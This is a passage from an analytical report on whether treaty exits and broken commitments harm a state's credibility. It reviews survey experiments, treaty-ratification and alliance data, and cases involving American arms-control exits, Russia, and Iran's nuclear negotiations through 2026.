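
Believing a government less didn't clearly make respondents less willing to cooperate with it. Those who learned of the earlier commitment were about as willing as the others to have the United States work with the Chinese or Japanese government. The gap between China and Japan also disappeared on this and the other alternative measures, such as trust in the government. This seems sensible, since a government can doubt another state's word and still negotiate with it, especially if the agreement includes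 inspections.

### Whether leaders would answer the same way

Researchers have defended using ordinary respondents by arguing that leaders should show the same effects more strongly. Renshon and colleagues expect officials to be better informed and more careful than the public, and therefore better at judging how much influence a foreign leader has. Cebul and colleagues think officials look further ahead and so should worry more about whether compliance will lead to further demands. They repeated their analysis on the respondents who most resembled policymakers and got similar results, though these respondents were still members of the public.

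Renshon and colleagues concede that a state's record may instead matter less to officials than to the public, either because officials have detailed knowledge to rely on or because they think crises have less in common. A foreign minister with satellite photographs, intercepted messages and specialist staff has much less need of a rule of thumb. Past behaviour had a smaller effect in the detailed Iran story than in the one about Country A, which is consistent with detailed knowledge reducing its influence, but the two stories differed in so many ways that the comparison is only suggestive.

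Respondents may also use a record only because the researcher showed it to them. Renshon and colleagues reply that hardly anyone could have guessed their full hypothesis, which concerned how a change of leader alters the effect of past behaviour, and how that depends on the leader's influence. This is a good defence of their finding about influence but a weaker one of the 45-point gap, because anyone who reads that a country backed down twice can guess why the story mentions it. They add that such experiments are better at showing that an effect exists, and in which direction, than at measuring its size in the real world.

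Some researchers have surveyed people who hold power. In *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018) ran an experiment with members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament. They tested signals that tie a leader's hands and signals that sink costs, which the state pays up front, as when it mobilizes troops. Both kinds made a state look more resolute to the legislators and to the public. Kertzer and colleagues also repeated part of their work with elite decision makers, who interpreted costly signals much as the American public did and also thought democracies less resolute.

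These results give some reason to generalize from the public to leaders, but they show agreement only about signals and types of government. They don't show that legislators give past behaviour the same weight as the public does. In a more relevant experiment, with American national security officials, the weight given to past behaviour depended on whether the official was a diplomat or a military officer. A state's record may therefore matter more or less to a rival depending on which officials influence the rival's leader.

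How likely leaders are to look up a record probably depends on whether they were party to the promise. Takei chose the Chinese and Japanese commitments partly because few Americans would know about them, so the experiment measured what happens when someone points out a broken promise. Governments often do this to each other, as when American politicians contrast China's talk of peace with its conduct, or China accuses Japan of abandoning pacifism. A government that gave up weapons in return for a promise won't need reminding when the other side breaks it, but one that only watched may.

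## What happens after states leave treaties or abandon allies

Governments have left treaties hundreds of times since 1945, and public records show which agreements other countries later joined. Unlike surveys, these records show what real governments did. But nearly all the recorded exits were legal, and a legal exit may not count as a broken promise.

### Leaving a treaty and breaking one

Most treaties contain a clause that lets a member withdraw, often after a period of notice. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires 90 days. If a treaty has no such clause, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) generally presumes that a member can't leave on its own. A state that stays in a treaty but stops complying has broken it. In serious cases the other members may suspend their own obligations, and they can use any court or sanctions the treaty provides. A state that withdraws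 by the rules avoids these consequences but remains liable for violations it committed as a member.

Helfer (2005) argues in *Exiting Treaties* that leaving a treaty openly can show respect for the rules. Most treaties have weak monitoring, so a government that finds an obligation burdensome can often cheat unnoticed. If it instead announces its departure, waits out the notice period and explains its reasons, it invites criticism it could have avoided. Other governments may reasonably conclude that it will follow the rules of the next treaty too. Exit clauses also work as insurance, because governments will promise more if they know they can leave when a promise turns out badly. Their partners accept that risk when they sign.

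However, Helfer thinks the harm from leaving a treaty depends on how often a country does it. If a country belongs to many treaties and rarely leaves one, a single exit should do it little more harm than declining to join would have done. But a country that leaves one treaty after another shows that it prefers to avoid such commitments, and Helfer expects this to harm it about as much as a record of violations would.

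The timing of an exit also matters, because a state can collect a treaty's benefits and leave before it has to do its part. Under the NPT, a government could accept help with a civilian nuclear programme, give 90 days' notice and then use the facilities to make weapons. Many investment treaties guard against a similar tactic by protecting existing investments for ten years after the treaty ends. Helfer thinks such exits damage a state's reputation as much as a violation does, while other governments more readily excuse a state that leaves because circumstances changed unexpectedly.

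Governments that want to punish a lawful exit may still do little about it. Trade sanctions hurt the country that imposes them, so each government would rather have another impose them. American law allowed sanctions against whaling countries, including those that had left the whaling convention, but the studies Helfer cites found that Washington had never imposed them. Governments lose less by declining to join the departing state in its next agreement, and treaty records show when they do this.

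### Fellow members and outsiders

In *Damaged Relations*, Schmidt collected 74,255 ratifications of and 1,430 withdrawals from 2,579 multilateral treaties in the United Nations Treaty Series from 1945 to 2010. Many of the withdrawals were cooperative, as when the members of the Warsaw Pact dissolved it together in 1991. Schmidt classified 572 as unilateral exits, in which one state leaves and the others remain bound. Because one exit can prompt others, the main analysis uses only the first exits from each treaty, 222 in all.

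Schmidt then counted how many of the departing state's existing treaties each other country ratified each year. In 1975, for example, Canada ratified four treaties that already included the United States, so its score towards the United States that year was four. Since the departing state is already in these treaties, the score depends on what the other country decides.

It is hard to know what would have happened without the exit, so Schmidt matched each fellow member of the abandoned treaty with up to five countries outside it. The matched countries had similar histories of joining treaties with the departing state, and resembled the member in trade, power and level of democracy. Schmidt then compared how the two groups changed. Suppose that members averaged 2 ratifications a year before an exit and 1.7 afterwards, while the outsiders went from 2 to 1.9. Members fell by 0.3 and outsiders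 by 0.1, so the estimated effect of the exit would be a fall of 0.2 ratifications a year.

Schmidt found that after a state left a treaty, the remaining members ratified 7.9% fewer treaties with it over the next seven years. For a typical treaty with 25 remaining members, that means about 339 ratifications instead of 368. The drop was 5.3% one year after the exit and 9.8% after four years. Ten years after the exit, members were still joining fewer treaties with the departing state than before it. Schmidt found no significant change among non-members.

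The fall was about the same whether or not the departing state changed leaders in the next six years. This is consistent with Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's dispute data but fits less well with the experiments by Renshon and colleagues, where a change of leader made a clear difference.

Fellow members reacted more strongly when a major power left, when the treaty had at least 20 members, and when the treaty was the charter of an international organization. For treaties with fewer than 19 members, Schmidt found no statistically significant effect. The effect was clearest after the Cold War, and in one version of the analysis it was indistinguishable from zero before about 1980. The average effect of 7.9% is a poor guide to what happens when a major power leaves an arms treaty with few members, because reactions were stronger when major powers left but weaker when treaties were small.

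Schmidt also tested whether leaving a treaty reduced cooperation on other subjects. After a state left an economic or security treaty, the other members entered fewer agreements with it of those kinds, and fewer on human rights and the environment. Exits from human rights and environmental treaties reduced later cooperation on those subjects, but had a weaker effect on economic and security agreements. Some of that weaker effect may have begun before the exit. Schmidt's explanation is that leaving a trade or security treaty directly hurts the other members, whereas the harm from leaving an environmental treaty falls on everyone.

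This is a problem for the strictest version of the idea that states have a separate reputation for each subject, but less so for Downs and Jones, who expected an exit from a highly valued agreement to worry partners in less valued ones. However, many treaties cover several subjects, and when Schmidt excluded those that fell into both groups, the effects across subjects were weaker.

### Three explanations for the fall

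Schmidt compares three accounts of how leaving a treaty affects later cooperation. If an exit gives a state a reputation for unreliability, every government that hears about it should become more cautious, including outsiders, since withdrawals are public. If an exit is only a by-product of changed interests or power, it should have no effect of its own, and cooperation should decline as those change, usually before the formal announcement. In the third account, Schmidt's own, governments react mainly to what they experience themselves. Fellow members lose the treaty's benefits and are drawn into the diplomatic quarrel over it, while outsiders only read about it.

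| | Fellow members' ratifications | Outsiders' ratifications |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation | Fall after the exit | Fall after the exit |
| By-product of changed interests | Fall before the exit | Little change |
| Direct experience | Fall after the exit | Little change |
| What Schmidt found | Fell after the exit, with no consistent fall before it | No significant change |

The by-product account is the closest of the three to Press's current calculus theory. A state has the same army and interests the day after it files a notice of withdrawal as the day before, so the notice shouldn't affect other governments if they look only at those. To check whether members had already begun to pull back, Schmidt reran the analysis with false exit dates one to five years early and found no consistent decline before the real date.

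The simple reputation theory fits no better, because outsiders saw the same exit and did not change their behavior. The pattern was milder in the dispute data, where countries that had only watched a retreat drew a weaker lesson from it than those directly involved.

A more careful reputation theory could still be consistent with Schmidt's result. Outsiders may conclude that the departing state didn't value that particular treaty, which tells them little about the treaties they share with it. Fellow members also took part in the failed negotiations, so they may know more about why the state left. Schmidt considers whether outsiders simply hadn't heard about the exits. If so, the gap between members and outsiders should have been widest for small, obscure treaties, but it was wider for large ones. This is good evidence against that explanation, but outsiders could have known about the exits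 without knowing the reasons for them.

Outsiders may react when the departing state is powerful. Schmidt's graphs show a slight fall in non-members' ratifications after major powers leave. The fall is too small to support a strong conclusion, but exits by major powers are the most relevant ones for judging the United States.

Schmidt's test doesn't fully rule out changed interests either. A new government might turn against a particular group of countries, leaving their treaty and quarreling with them about everything else in the same year. Cooperation with those countries would then fall sharply at the time of the exit, while cooperation with countries outside the treaty would stay the same. The test is much better at excluding a gradual drift apart than a sudden break of this kind.

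### France and NATO in 1966

In Schmidt's main historical case, France withdrew in March 1966 from the NATO treaty on the status of allied forces, forcing American troops and the alliance's headquarters to leave the country. The withdrawal was hardly a surprise, because Charles de Gaulle had said in 1958 that he would quit NATO if he governed France, and the other members had been preparing since the summer of 1965. If governments reacted only to new information about French interests, the announcement should have made little difference.

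President Lyndon Johnson told American officials to be polite and to avoid reprisals "no matter what the temptation", but they were still angry. When de Gaulle told the secretary of state, Dean Rusk, that American troops must leave France, Rusk asked whether that included those buried in military cemeteries. Charles Bohlen, the American ambassador in Paris, had urged civility before France withdrew but then called for retribution. American and West German officials then sought tougher terms for keeping French troops in Germany.

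The Soviet Union, which wasn't a member of the treaty, reacted very differently. Its ambassador in Paris said Moscow would be happy to sign an alliance or non-aggression pact with France. Schmidt takes this as a sign that Soviet leaders weren't worried about French reliability. That may be right, but they also had an obvious interest in dividing NATO and could have made the offer without trusting de Gaulle.

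From 1966, NATO members' ratifications of treaties alongside France fell relative to other countries', but they recovered by 1972, soon after de Gaulle's death. Many allies had blamed him personally for France's exit and expected to wait him out. France may be an exception, since a change of leader made little difference in Schmidt's wider data. Still, the French case suggests that a state can recover faster if others attribute its exit to one unusual person.

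The case also shows how hard it is to tell punishment from distrust. Bohlen wanted to punish France for what it had done, which is different from expecting it to break its next promise. Downs and Jones suggested telling the two apart by looking at where other states cut back, but Schmidt's totals don't show whether members avoided the agreements in which another French exit would have hurt them most.

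### What ratifications can show about trust

Only 9 of the 222 first exits were from security treaties. Schmidt's finding about economic and security treaties combined rests on 129 exits, 121 of them from treaties classed as economic, so it mostly concerns trade, finance and shipping. A rival may react much more strongly, or differently, to the end of an arms treaty.

Schmidt also excludes bilateral treaties, because the UN records usually don't show which side ended them. In these treaties, a broken promise has a single, obvious victim. If direct experience matters as much as Schmidt thinks, the effect could be larger for bilateral treaties, but the data can't confirm it.

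The records also omit states that stopped complying without formally withdrawing. Schmidt expects these missing cases to make the estimated damage too small, since open violations should cause more anger. Of the 222 first exits, only two broke the treaty's rules on notice. Britain gave four days' notice instead of three months when it left a European agreement on visas for refugees in 2003, and China left the International Rice Commission without the required six months' notice. The data therefore can't test Helfer's claim that exit does less damage than breach, but they do show that states that follow the rules when leaving still suffer some damage.

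The main limit of this evidence is that ratifying a treaty doesn't show that a government believes a rival's promises. A government can join a fisheries convention alongside a state it deeply distrusts because dozens of other countries are also members. It can also stay out for reasons unrelated to trust, such as a crowded parliamentary calendar. In a crisis, by contrast, it has to decide within days whether another state will do as it says. A 7.9% fall in ratifications therefore doesn't mean that the credibility of the departing state's promises fell by 7.9%.

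Counts of treaty ratifications also leave out what may be the most serious consequences of breaking a commitment. Blandford, writing on international law, argues that when a state violates a security commitment, its rivals arm themselves, form hostile alliances and refuse to cooperate with it informally.

### Allies who broke their word

Research on military alliances is more relevant to security promises. An alliance is a promise to help rather than an assurance, but in both cases a government that relies on the wrong partner may suffer for it in a war.

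Gibler (2008), in *The Costs of Reneging*, found that a leader's record of keeping or breaking alliance commitments affected both whether states formed new alliances and how they behaved in disputes. Kimball and Alatassi (2009), in *Previous commitments & future promises*, objected that the analysis did not consider how power and democracy might alter the effect of a bad record. A powerful state with a bad record may still be an attractive ally because it contributes so much to the alliance.

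Crescenzi, Kathman and colleagues studied alliances from 1816 to 2000 in *Reliability, Reputation, and Alliance Formation* (2012) and found that states known for upholding their agreements were significantly more likely to join future ones. They theorize that a government learns from how a potential partner has treated countries like its own. This is hard to reconcile with Schmidt's finding that outsiders didn't react. One possible explanation is that governments have much more reason to investigate another state's past when choosing an ally than when ratifying a convention on shipping standards.

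Governments also seem to consider the circumstances in which a state broke its word. *How International Reputation Matters* (LeVeck and Narang 2017) compared alliance violations in "harder times", when many states were breaking their alliances, with those in easier times, when few were. States that had broken alliances in harder times were more likely to find new allies than those that had done so in easier times. This fits the worked example of a treaty exit, in which leaving did much less damage when a reliable state might also have left.

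Unreliable states still find allies, but on different terms. Narang and LeVeck's *International reputation and alliance portfolios* counts 71 violations among 272 alliances between 1919 and 1989, then examines the alliances that violators joined later. It compares a government choosing allies to an investor spreading risk. If a country has one ally with a 70% chance of joining it in a war, it has a 30% chance of fighting alone. With three such allies that decide independently, the chance of fighting alone falls to 2.7%. But if the same regional crisis would keep all three out of the war, the extra allies provide hardly any protection.

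Narang and LeVeck found that for each past violation, a state's next alliance was about 4% more likely to have several members instead of only two. Within these larger alliances, members' records of violations were less closely correlated, which spreads the risk, and less reliable members tended to be militarily stronger. Countries in a two-member alliance with an unreliable partner signed more two-member alliances with others. But adding past violations to the statistical model explained only about one more percentage point of the variation in which kind of alliance states joined.

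Partners can also ask for stricter terms. According to Narang and LeVeck, research by Michaela Mattes found that states with a history of violations got treaties with more precise terms, more links to other issues and more joint military institutions. Counting only alliances would miss these changes and might suggest that a state's record didn't matter.

A rival that receives a promise of restraint has fewer of these options. It can demand more precise terms, but it can't spread the risk by getting similar promises from other countries, because those countries don't control the army it fears. If it doubts the promise, it has to insist on safeguards or prepare to defend itself.

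### Leaving international organizations

In *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, a 2026 policy brief for the United Nations University, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas count 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year across all countries and organizations. They find no increase in recent years. By some calculations, states carry out only about 10% of their threats to leave.

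Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas argue that governments usually leave an international organization as a last attempt to change it, after persuasion, voting and withholding money have failed. Those that leave tend to have policy preferences far from the other members' and to be losing power relative to them. This gives some support to the by-product account, since the disagreement comes before the exit. But they also conclude that leaving damages a country's reputation as a reliable partner, both with other governments and in markets, so the exit may do harm of its own even if changed interests explain it.

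There is some evidence of such harm in bilateral deals, which Schmidt had to exclude. *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas 2024) cites Bakaki and Böhmelt's finding that countries leaving an economic organization were less likely to make bilateral trade agreements the following year. The finding covers only trade and a single year, so we can infer little from it about arms control, but it suggests that the damage isn't confined to large multilateral treaties.

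International organizations usually survive a member's withdrawal. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas studied 532 of them and found that withdrawals generally didn't make an organization more likely to collapse, although the departure of a founding member did. Schmidt (2024), in *Treaty withdrawal and the development of international law*, found that remaining members often respond to an exit by reforming the treaty. But similar treaties with comparable members were reformed less often, and this decrease outweighed the added reforms to the original treaty. The damaged relations seem to have obstructed negotiations over those other treaties.

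About half of the states that leave an organization eventually return. The Netherlands left the International Whaling Commission in 1959, came back in 1962, left again in 1970 and returned in 1977. The United States has left and rejoined UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, twice. A rival therefore has some reason to expect that a later government will reverse a withdrawal.

When a state leaves an agreement and later returns, the lasting damage depends on what happens in the meantime. A country that rejoins a cultural agency can start paying its dues again, and little is lost. But if a state leaves an arms treaty and builds the weapons the treaty banned, the other side may have built them too before a new government offers to rejoin.

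## What rivals did after the American exits

The American exits that mattered most to Russia and Iran were from four arms agreements, and we can learn little about these from Schmidt's averages. Two of the agreements were in practice between Washington and Moscow alone. Four cases are too few for statistics, but we can compare what each rival did next with what the two theories predict.

### The exits of 2002 to 2020

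| Agreement | American exit | Stated reason | Legal form | Who stayed bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972, which limited missile defences | June 2002 | Missile threats from terrorists and smaller hostile states | Six months' notice, as the treaty allowed | Nobody |
| Iran nuclear deal, 2015, which traded nuclear limits for sanctions relief | May 2018 | The limits expired too soon and ignored Iran's missiles and allied militias | A presidential decision to leave a political agreement that had no exit clause | Iran, Britain, China, France, Germany and Russia |
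| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | August 2019 | Russia had deployed a missile that the treaty banned | Six months' notice | Nobody in practice, since Russia suspended the treaty too |
| Open Skies Treaty, 1992, which let members fly unarmed observation planes over each other | November 2020 | Russia had restricted flights over parts of its territory | Six months' notice | The 33 other members, including Russia |

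These exits differ in how much a rival can learn from them about American reliability. The Obama administration, which wanted to keep the INF Treaty, first publicly accused Russia of breaking it in 2014, and NATO's members backed the accusation in 2018. In the worked example, a rival's forecast that the next promise would be kept fell much less after an exit in response to cheating than after an ordinary exit. Russia denied cheating, but its leaders knew the missile's range. If the missile did exceed the treaty's limit, they had little reason to think worse of American promises in general. The same applies, less strongly, to Open Skies, where the dispute was about flights over Kaliningrad and near the Georgian border.

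George W. Bush gave notice and left the ABM Treaty because it forbade a missile defence he wanted to build. He didn't cite any Russian violation as justification.

The exit from the Iran deal should have done the most damage to America's reputation for reliability. *Assessing the Islamabad MOU and the U.S.-Iran Nuclear Negotiations* (2026), by the Arms Control Association, a Washington group that campaigns for such agreements, notes that Donald Trump left the deal despite Iran's compliance, which international inspectors had also reported at the time. By then Iran had done much of what it had agreed to do, including shipping about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia and filling the core of a reactor with concrete.

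American exits were not new. *After Exit* (Heinkelmann-Wild 2021) counts 115 American withdrawals from multilateral institutions between 1945 and 2020, or about three every two years. The count is generous, since it includes funding cuts and treaties that the United States signed but never ratified. Even so, a rival that remembered earlier exits should have been less surprised by another in 2002 than a rival that had only seen the United States stay.

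### New START, the later exits and the promises kept

New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. The two governments extended it by five years in early 2021. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 but said it would keep to the limits. Unlike the other agreements, the treaty ran until it expired, on 5 February 2026. Its text allowed only one extension, so the United States broke no promise by letting it lapse.

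Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to New START's limits for another year if the Americans did the same. In their podcast episode *(Just Like) New START is Over*, Lewis and Stein (2026) mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. By August, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), Washington had shown no interest in keeping the limits and wanted a better agreement that included China.

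In 2025 the second Trump administration announced another American exit from UNESCO, which takes effect on 31 December 2026. In January 2026 it said it would also leave 66 international bodies, about half of them part of the United Nations. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas point out that the list contains only a handful of the roughly 90 formal intergovernmental organizations to which the United States belongs. Among that handful are the International Tropical Timber Organization and the International Lead and Zinc Study Group. Downs and Jones would expect Moscow to learn very little about American reliability on missile treaties from an exit from the timber organization.

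Exits also get more attention than compliance. During the same years the United States met the New START limits by the 2018 deadline. In 2023 it finished the expensive job of destroying its declared chemical weapons, 11 years after the date it had promised. In 2018 Trump threatened to leave both NATO and the Universal Postal Union but left neither. A fair record of American reliability would include all of this and give the most weight to promises that were hard to keep, such as the one to destroy the chemical weapons, even though it was kept late.

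### What each theory predicts

If rivals judge by the record, a government that has just seen an American exit should refuse to deal at the next negotiation, give American promises less weight, or demand its benefits up front. If rivals judge by present interests, it should deal whenever the terms suit it, on much the same conditions as before.

Refusal is the easiest response to observe, but a government can distrust Washington deeply and still sign. Suppose a deal requires a rival to give up something worth 40 in return for sanctions relief worth 100. If all the relief comes last, the deal is worth signing only if the rival sees more than a 40% chance of getting it, so a rival that puts the chance at 30% will refuse. If half the relief comes at the start, the same rival can expect 50 plus 30% of the other 50, or 65 in all, and should accept, although it is just as distrustful and shows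 this only in the order of the steps.

A government in a strong bargaining position will also ask for early benefits. Offering a rival the choice between a smaller benefit now and a larger one later can help distinguish bargaining strength from distrust. A government that expects Washington to deliver should choose a benefit worth 100 next year over one worth 60 today, but a government that puts the chance of delivery at 50% should take the 60.

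### Why public complaints are weak evidence

Officials in Moscow and Tehran constantly say that nobody can trust the United States. They would have good reasons to say so even if they didn't believe it. It helps them demand better terms, blame the United States if talks fail, and appeal to the public at home.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an analyst sees a 50% chance that a foreign government distrusts Washington. A distrustful government would complain in public 95% of the time, and one that trusted Washington well enough but wanted better terms would complain 85% of the time. Hearing a complaint should therefore raise the analyst's estimate only from 50% to 53%. Suppose instead that the government turns down money it badly needs because a later president might cancel the arrangement. If a distrustful government would do that 50% of the time and a trusting one 10% of the time,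 the estimate should rise from 50% to 83%.

On 31 October 2026, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, told reporters that Iran saw "no need to meet with the Americans at this stage" (Arms Control Association, *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks*, 2026). The same day, i24NEWS relayed reports that Iranian negotiators had travelled to Doha and that an American delegation was expected there for direct talks (*Draft US-Iran framework outlines possible transfer of enriched uranium to 3rd country*, 2026). The reports came from unnamed sources and may have been wrong. But two weeks earlier, Araghchi himself had said there was no honesty on the American side while describing Iran's own proposal as "still on the table" (Arms Control Association, *U.S., Iran Threaten Escalation as Diplomacy Stalls*, 2026).

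Russian complaints need the same caution. In *Гатилов*, a report for Russian state television, Mamrov (2026) quotes Gennady Gatilov, Russia's envoy to the UN in Geneva, blaming Washington's "destructive position" for the failure to extend New START. The treaty didn't provide for a second extension, and Russia had suspended it three years earlier. Washington had declined only Putin's informal offer.

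Friendly statements are no better as evidence than hostile ones. A government can offer talks that it expects Washington to reject, and so look reasonable without conceding anything.

Russian and Iranian files from these years are closed, so we have nothing like the papers Press read on Berlin. The next best evidence is conduct that left the government worse off in some way, such as keeping a stockpile under sanctions or refusing a good offer because of the order of its steps. Even then, the government might have done the same thing for another reason.

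### Russia

Russia's first response to the American exit from the ABM Treaty was to sign another arms treaty with Bush. In May 2002, after Bush had given notice but before the exit took effect, he and Putin agreed to cut their deployed strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 each by the end of 2012. Putin had wanted a written treaty, while Bush would have accepted a handshake, which suggests that Putin wanted to bind the United States. But the treaty contained no inspections of its own and let either side leave on three months' notice, half the period in the ABM Treaty. If Russia had concluded that the United States drops inconvenient treaties, it would hardly have accepted one that was easier to leave. However, Russia couldn't afford to keep its old arsenal and would have had to shrink it anyway, so it risked very little by signing. The episode favours the view that rivals judge a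 state's credibility by its present interests rather than its record.

Russia also hedged. The day after the ABM exit took effect, it declared itself no longer bound by START II, a treaty not yet in force that would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads. It later developed weapons designed to get past missile defences, which Putin presented in 2018 as an answer to the American exit. These weapons are better evidence than a speech because they were expensive, but they don't favour either theory, since both predict this response. American interceptors threatened Russia's ability to retaliate, so they would have worried Moscow even if Washington had never left a treaty.

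The extension of New START looks like a clearer test. The United States had left the INF Treaty in August 2019 and Open Skies in November 2020. Joe Biden took office on 20 January 2021, and within a week he and Putin agreed to extend New START for the full five years, with no changes to its terms. Russia didn't demand compensation for the earlier exits or a guarantee against another.

Putin offered to extend New START without preconditions in December 2019, when Trump was still in office and had just left the INF Treaty. The Trump administration held out for a broader agreement, and the American position changed only in January 2021. Rivals partly attach a reputation to the leader, but the change of president does not explain Russia's willingness to extend the treaty, because Russia had made the offer before it.

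This counts against the idea that a run of exits makes a rival refuse to deal. It is weaker evidence against milder versions of past actions theory, for two reasons. First, both recent exits were responses to alleged Russian violations, so even a Russian government that took the record seriously might have learned little from them. Second, New START required very little trust, because each side could count the other's missiles by satellite and inspection, and Russia could put more warheads on its existing missiles if the Americans left. Russia therefore had little to lose from a broken promise. In terms of the earlier insurance example, a rival that sees a 46% chance of a broken promise shouldn't pay 10 for protection against a loss of 5.

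Russia's treatment of Open Skies in the same month is consistent with this. After the American exit, Russia asked the remaining members to promise in writing that they wouldn't pass their photographs of Russia to Washington, and that they would still allow flights over American bases in Europe. It didn't get the assurances it wanted, and on 15 January 2021 it announced that it would leave too. Within two weeks, Russia began to quit one treaty and agreed to prolong another, although the American record was the same in both cases. New START still bound the United States, while Open Skies no longer did. This favours the explanation based on present interests, though the request for written promises shows some suspicion that the allies would help the United States keep the treaty's benefits after leaving it.

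Russia's later conduct changed with the war in Ukraine. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) recounts that the United States and Russia held three meetings of a dialogue on strategic stability before the invasion of February 2022, and that Washington broke off the dialogue afterwards. When Putin suspended New START in 2023, he cited Western support for Ukraine, including help with attacks on the bases of Russia's nuclear bombers. If Russia had been worried mainly about American reliability, it would have had more reason to suspend the treaty in 2020 than in 2023.

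Since the treaty expired, Russia has kept asking for new limits from the same president who left the INF and Open Skies treaties. DeCamp (2026), in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, reports that the Kremlin complained in September that negotiations were overdue. Russia has a clear interest in new limits. Mamrov reports that Gatilov worries the United States is ready to load stored warheads back onto its missiles and refit some of its aircraft for nuclear weapons. But Russia offered to keep the old limits only as long as Washington did too, which would have required almost no trust, and Kommersant's source said in August that Moscow saw no point in further initiatives.

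On 19 November 2026, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their declaration included no steps toward limiting weapons. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), Putin said the declaration would not force countries to comply. Because it binds nobody, Russia's participation doesn't show whether it trusts American promises.

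China belonged to neither the INF nor the Open Skies Treaty. Trump said that morning that the Chinese would stop building nuclear weapons if he cut 2,000 of his own. Beijing had long insisted that the two largest nuclear powers make deep cuts first, so the demand can't be a response to the recent exits. It probably reflects the difference in the size of the arsenals. Because such a demand came after so many exits, it could easily be mistaken for a sign that China distrusted the United States and wanted it to act first.

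### Iran between the exit and the strikes

Iran had much more reason than Russia to change its opinion of American promises. It had kept to the deal and had already given up the uranium, and it was the main victim of the exit. Schmidt reports the Iranian president's claim that the exit had destroyed mutual trust.

Iran stayed within the nuclear deal's limits for a year after the United States left. In May 2019 it began to exceed them in stages, describing each stage as reversible. By April 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%, far above the deal's limit of 3.67% and close to the roughly 90% that weapons generally use. When Israel attacked in June 2025, Iran had about 440 kg of the 60% material, enough for around ten bombs if enriched further.

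Up to this point the Iranian case favours neither theory, because reciprocity explains much of that stockpile without lost trust. The United States had reimposed sanctions and, as Heinkelmann-Wild notes, pressured the remaining members, so Iran was no longer getting most of what it had signed for. Even a government with no view about American character would have stopped complying once it lost those benefits. Other events also pushed Iran to enrich more. Its parliament ordered more enrichment in December 2020, days after the assassination of a leading nuclear scientist, and the move to 60% followed sabotage at the Natanz enrichment plant.

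The talks of 2021 and 2022 are more informative. Iran returned to negotiations in Vienna in April 2021, less than three months after Biden took office, as current calculus theory would predict. But it refused to meet the Americans directly, so they passed messages through the Europeans. Iran wanted sanctions lifted, and time to verify this, before it reversed its nuclear steps. It also wanted a guarantee that no later president would leave the deal again. Biden's negotiators replied that they couldn't bind his successors. Iran then sought protection it could control itself, such as storing its advanced centrifuges under seal instead of destroying them.

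In 2015 Iran had accepted nearly the opposite arrangement. It had to ship out its uranium and dismantle equipment first, and most of the sanctions relief came only after inspectors confirmed the work.

Republicans publicly opposed a deal with Iran both in 2015 and under Biden, but by the second occasion a president had actually left one. In March 2015, 47 Republican senators wrote to Iran's leaders to warn them that the next president could revoke the deal "with the stroke of a pen." Iran signed anyway, and moved first. A supporter of Press could say that Iran was later looking at present American politics, since Republicans were openly promising to leave any deal that Biden made, and a sensible forecast needed no theory about American reliability. But that does not explain why public opposition had not stopped Iran from signing and moving first in 2015.

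The demand for a guarantee also suggests that the Iranians did not blame the exit on Trump alone, since otherwise they could have relied on Biden's word for at least four years. But they may also have had a practical reason for the demand. The French oil company Total had left Iran in 2018 for fear of American sanctions, and few firms would return for a deal that might last only until the next election. In that case the record mattered partly because companies remembered it. Iran's leaders could have trusted Biden completely and still expected sanctions relief to be worth less than in 2015.

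The negotiations failed in the late summer of 2022, and the American exit was only one of several reasons. The two sides were also arguing about an inspectors' investigation into old traces of uranium and about American sanctions on the Revolutionary Guards. Iran had a less conciliatory new president, Ebrahim Raisi, and a larger nuclear programme to bargain with. The failure itself therefore doesn't show much, but the change in the terms Iran asked for is the best evidence for past actions theory in any of these cases, because it came before any American strike on Iranian nuclear sites and because it meant two more years of sanctions for Iran.

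### Talks and force, 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 Iran began new talks with the United States under Trump, who had left the previous deal while Iran was keeping to it. A strict version of past actions theory has trouble explaining this, and a change of leader can't be the reason, since Trump was president both times. Present circumstances explain it well enough. Sanctions were hurting Iran, Trump was threatening to bomb it, and it had lost much of the protection its allies in Lebanon and Syria used to provide.

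Israel attacked Iran on 13 June, two days before the sixth round of talks, and American aircraft struck three nuclear sites on 22 June. Talks resumed in February 2026 and were still under way about three weeks later, when the United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February. Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz to most shipping, and a ceasefire followed in April.

Any Iranian conduct after June 2025 could therefore be a response to the exit, the strikes or both, but dates help to separate them. Inspectors remained in Iran for seven years after the American exit, although Iran restricted their work from 2021. Iran suspended their access to the bombed sites only after the strikes. Shortly before the attack, it had told them about another enrichment facility at Isfahan, which they were due to visit on the day Israel struck. In November 2026 they were still asking for the facility's design.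 The strikes, rather than the exit, are the obvious cause of this loss of access and information.

The influence of America's record cannot be fully separated from that of present interests and power. Iran accumulated its uranium enriched to 60% after the United States left the nuclear deal, and the United States and Israel later cited that uranium as their reason to attack.

On 17 June 2026 Trump and the Iranian president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum to end the war. Iran Watch's *Islamabad Memorandum of Understanding* (2026) sets out in detail who does what first. On signing, the United States was to start lifting its naval blockade and to issue waivers for Iranian oil exports. Iran was to let ships through the strait without charge for 60 days, and its only nuclear obligation was to leave its programme as it was. Talks on a final deal would start once these first steps were under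 way and continue only as long as both sides kept carrying them out.

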